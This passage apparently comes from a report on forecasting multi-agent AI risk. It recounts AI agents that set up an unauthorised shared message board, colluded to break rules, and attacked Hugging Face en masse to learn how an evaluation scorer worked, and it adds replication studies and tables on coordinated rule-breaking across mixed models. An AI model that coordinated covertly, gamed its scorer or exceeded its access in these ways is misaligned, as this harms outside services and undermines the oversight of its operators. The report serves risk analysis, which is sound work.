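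Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, but most stuck agents would use one that already existed. A developer who tests 1,000 isolated agents has a 90% chance of seeing no board. If the developer launches 20,000 agents that share a service, the chance that at least one starts a board is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Testing typical agents in isolation doesn't measure how the most unusual agent behaves or how readily the others follow it, and the group's behaviour depends on both.

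In OpenAI's tests, one agent started the main board by asking for help. METR found that another agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. A forecaster who assumed each agent would only pursue its own score would have missed this.

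A forecaster with both the template and the May report could reasonably have assigned a high probability to the board's return after the service was rebuilt, because the tasks, the models' tendencies and the need for a shared service all remained.

#### What only hindsight shows

Even with the template, nobody could reasonably have forecast that the target would be Hugging Face or that there would be 700 attackers. The agents went there mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't. A forecaster would have had to predict that mistake to predict the attack in any detail.

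Some of the evidence that now looks most relevant also came from the investigation. After using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring tools, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI believes the communication began because the model had generalised from training in which agents were supposed to work together, but it formed this explanation after the event.

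Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. One of METR's investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "an absolutely wild incident" and listed what had surprised her. Evidently, people who had thought about such risks for years could expect this kind of event and still be surprised by its form.

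Advance runs might have narrowed the gap. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated a similar situation in which half of the agents couldn't finish their tasks. One line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it. That was enough for some agents to start coordinating there. When the line listed a read-only service instead, significantly fewer agents used the board. But the replication reproduced only the beginning of the incident. None of the 233 agents holding the keys that the others needed opened the board, so no key was shared.

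A second reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), told the agents in their instructions that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents when it helped. They then contacted other agents much more often. The researchers call this crude evidence that training agents to collaborate could also increase unwanted coordination. Both teams knew what they were looking for when they designed their tests. Somebody working in June would first have had to think of a shared board, and the template is meant to help with that step.

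### Mixed models, histories and owners

Almost all of this evidence comes from groups in which the agents shared a model, a prompt or a task. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. Some support for this comes from work cited by Cahyono, in which Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family more often converge on the same choice when they can't communicate.

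Mixing models did not reliably prevent joint rule-breaking in Cahyono's experiment, though. As a comparison, Cahyono ran pairs of new agents with no shared history and counted the runs in which both broke the rule together at least twice within five episodes. Adding up the results for each combination gives:

| Pair of new agents | Runs in which joint rule-breaking formed |
|---|---|
| Two GPT-6 Luna | 2 of 15 |
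| Two Gemini | 4 of 15 |
| Two DeepSeek | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna and Gemini | 3 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek | 14 of 30 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 21 of 30 |

The overall rate was 47% for same-model pairs and 42% for mixed pairs, which is hardly a difference. A DeepSeek agent made a pair more likely to break the rule, whichever model its partner used. The operator would therefore learn more from knowing which models its sellers use than from knowing that they use several. The earlier pricing experiments support this, since mixing models didn't consistently lower prices.

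Replacing one agent from an established pair with a different model didn't solve the problem either. While the rewards continued, the resulting pairs started breaking rules together within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new.

Different histories had a much larger effect. Cahyono also stopped the rewards and replaced one agent with a new copy of the same model. The remaining GPT-6 Luna agents kept accepting unchecked work in 73% of their verdicts, while the new copies never did. The old agents and new copies had the same weights and rule and differed only in what they remembered. Two sellers that rent the same pricing agent might likewise behave quite differently after a few months in different markets. But when the rewards continued, the new copies often learned the same habit, so a shared incentive can make histories more alike again.

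The effect of different owners is harder to judge, because in these experiments the same researchers wrote the instructions for every agent. Agents' behaviour should vary more when their owners want different things. But if most owners keep the vendor's default prompt, having 100 of them may make little difference.

Variety also doesn't reduce every kind of risk. Suppose the marketplace's 100 pricing agents come from ten vendors with ten customers each. Agents from the same vendor always make the invoice mistake together, and different vendors' agents make it independently.

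| | All independent | Ten groups of ten | All identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 9.9 | 99 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of more than five | 0.05% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 50 | Almost zero | Almost zero | 1% |

With ten vendors instead of one, the operator no longer has to worry about the whole marketplace failing at once. But if its staff can handle only five mistakes a day, they will face more than that almost ten times as often as with a single vendor. If one mistake can cause serious harm, as when one agent starts a message board that others will use, full independence is the worst of the three arrangements. The operator therefore has to determine how many agents it would take to cause the harm before it can judge whether a more varied group would be safer.
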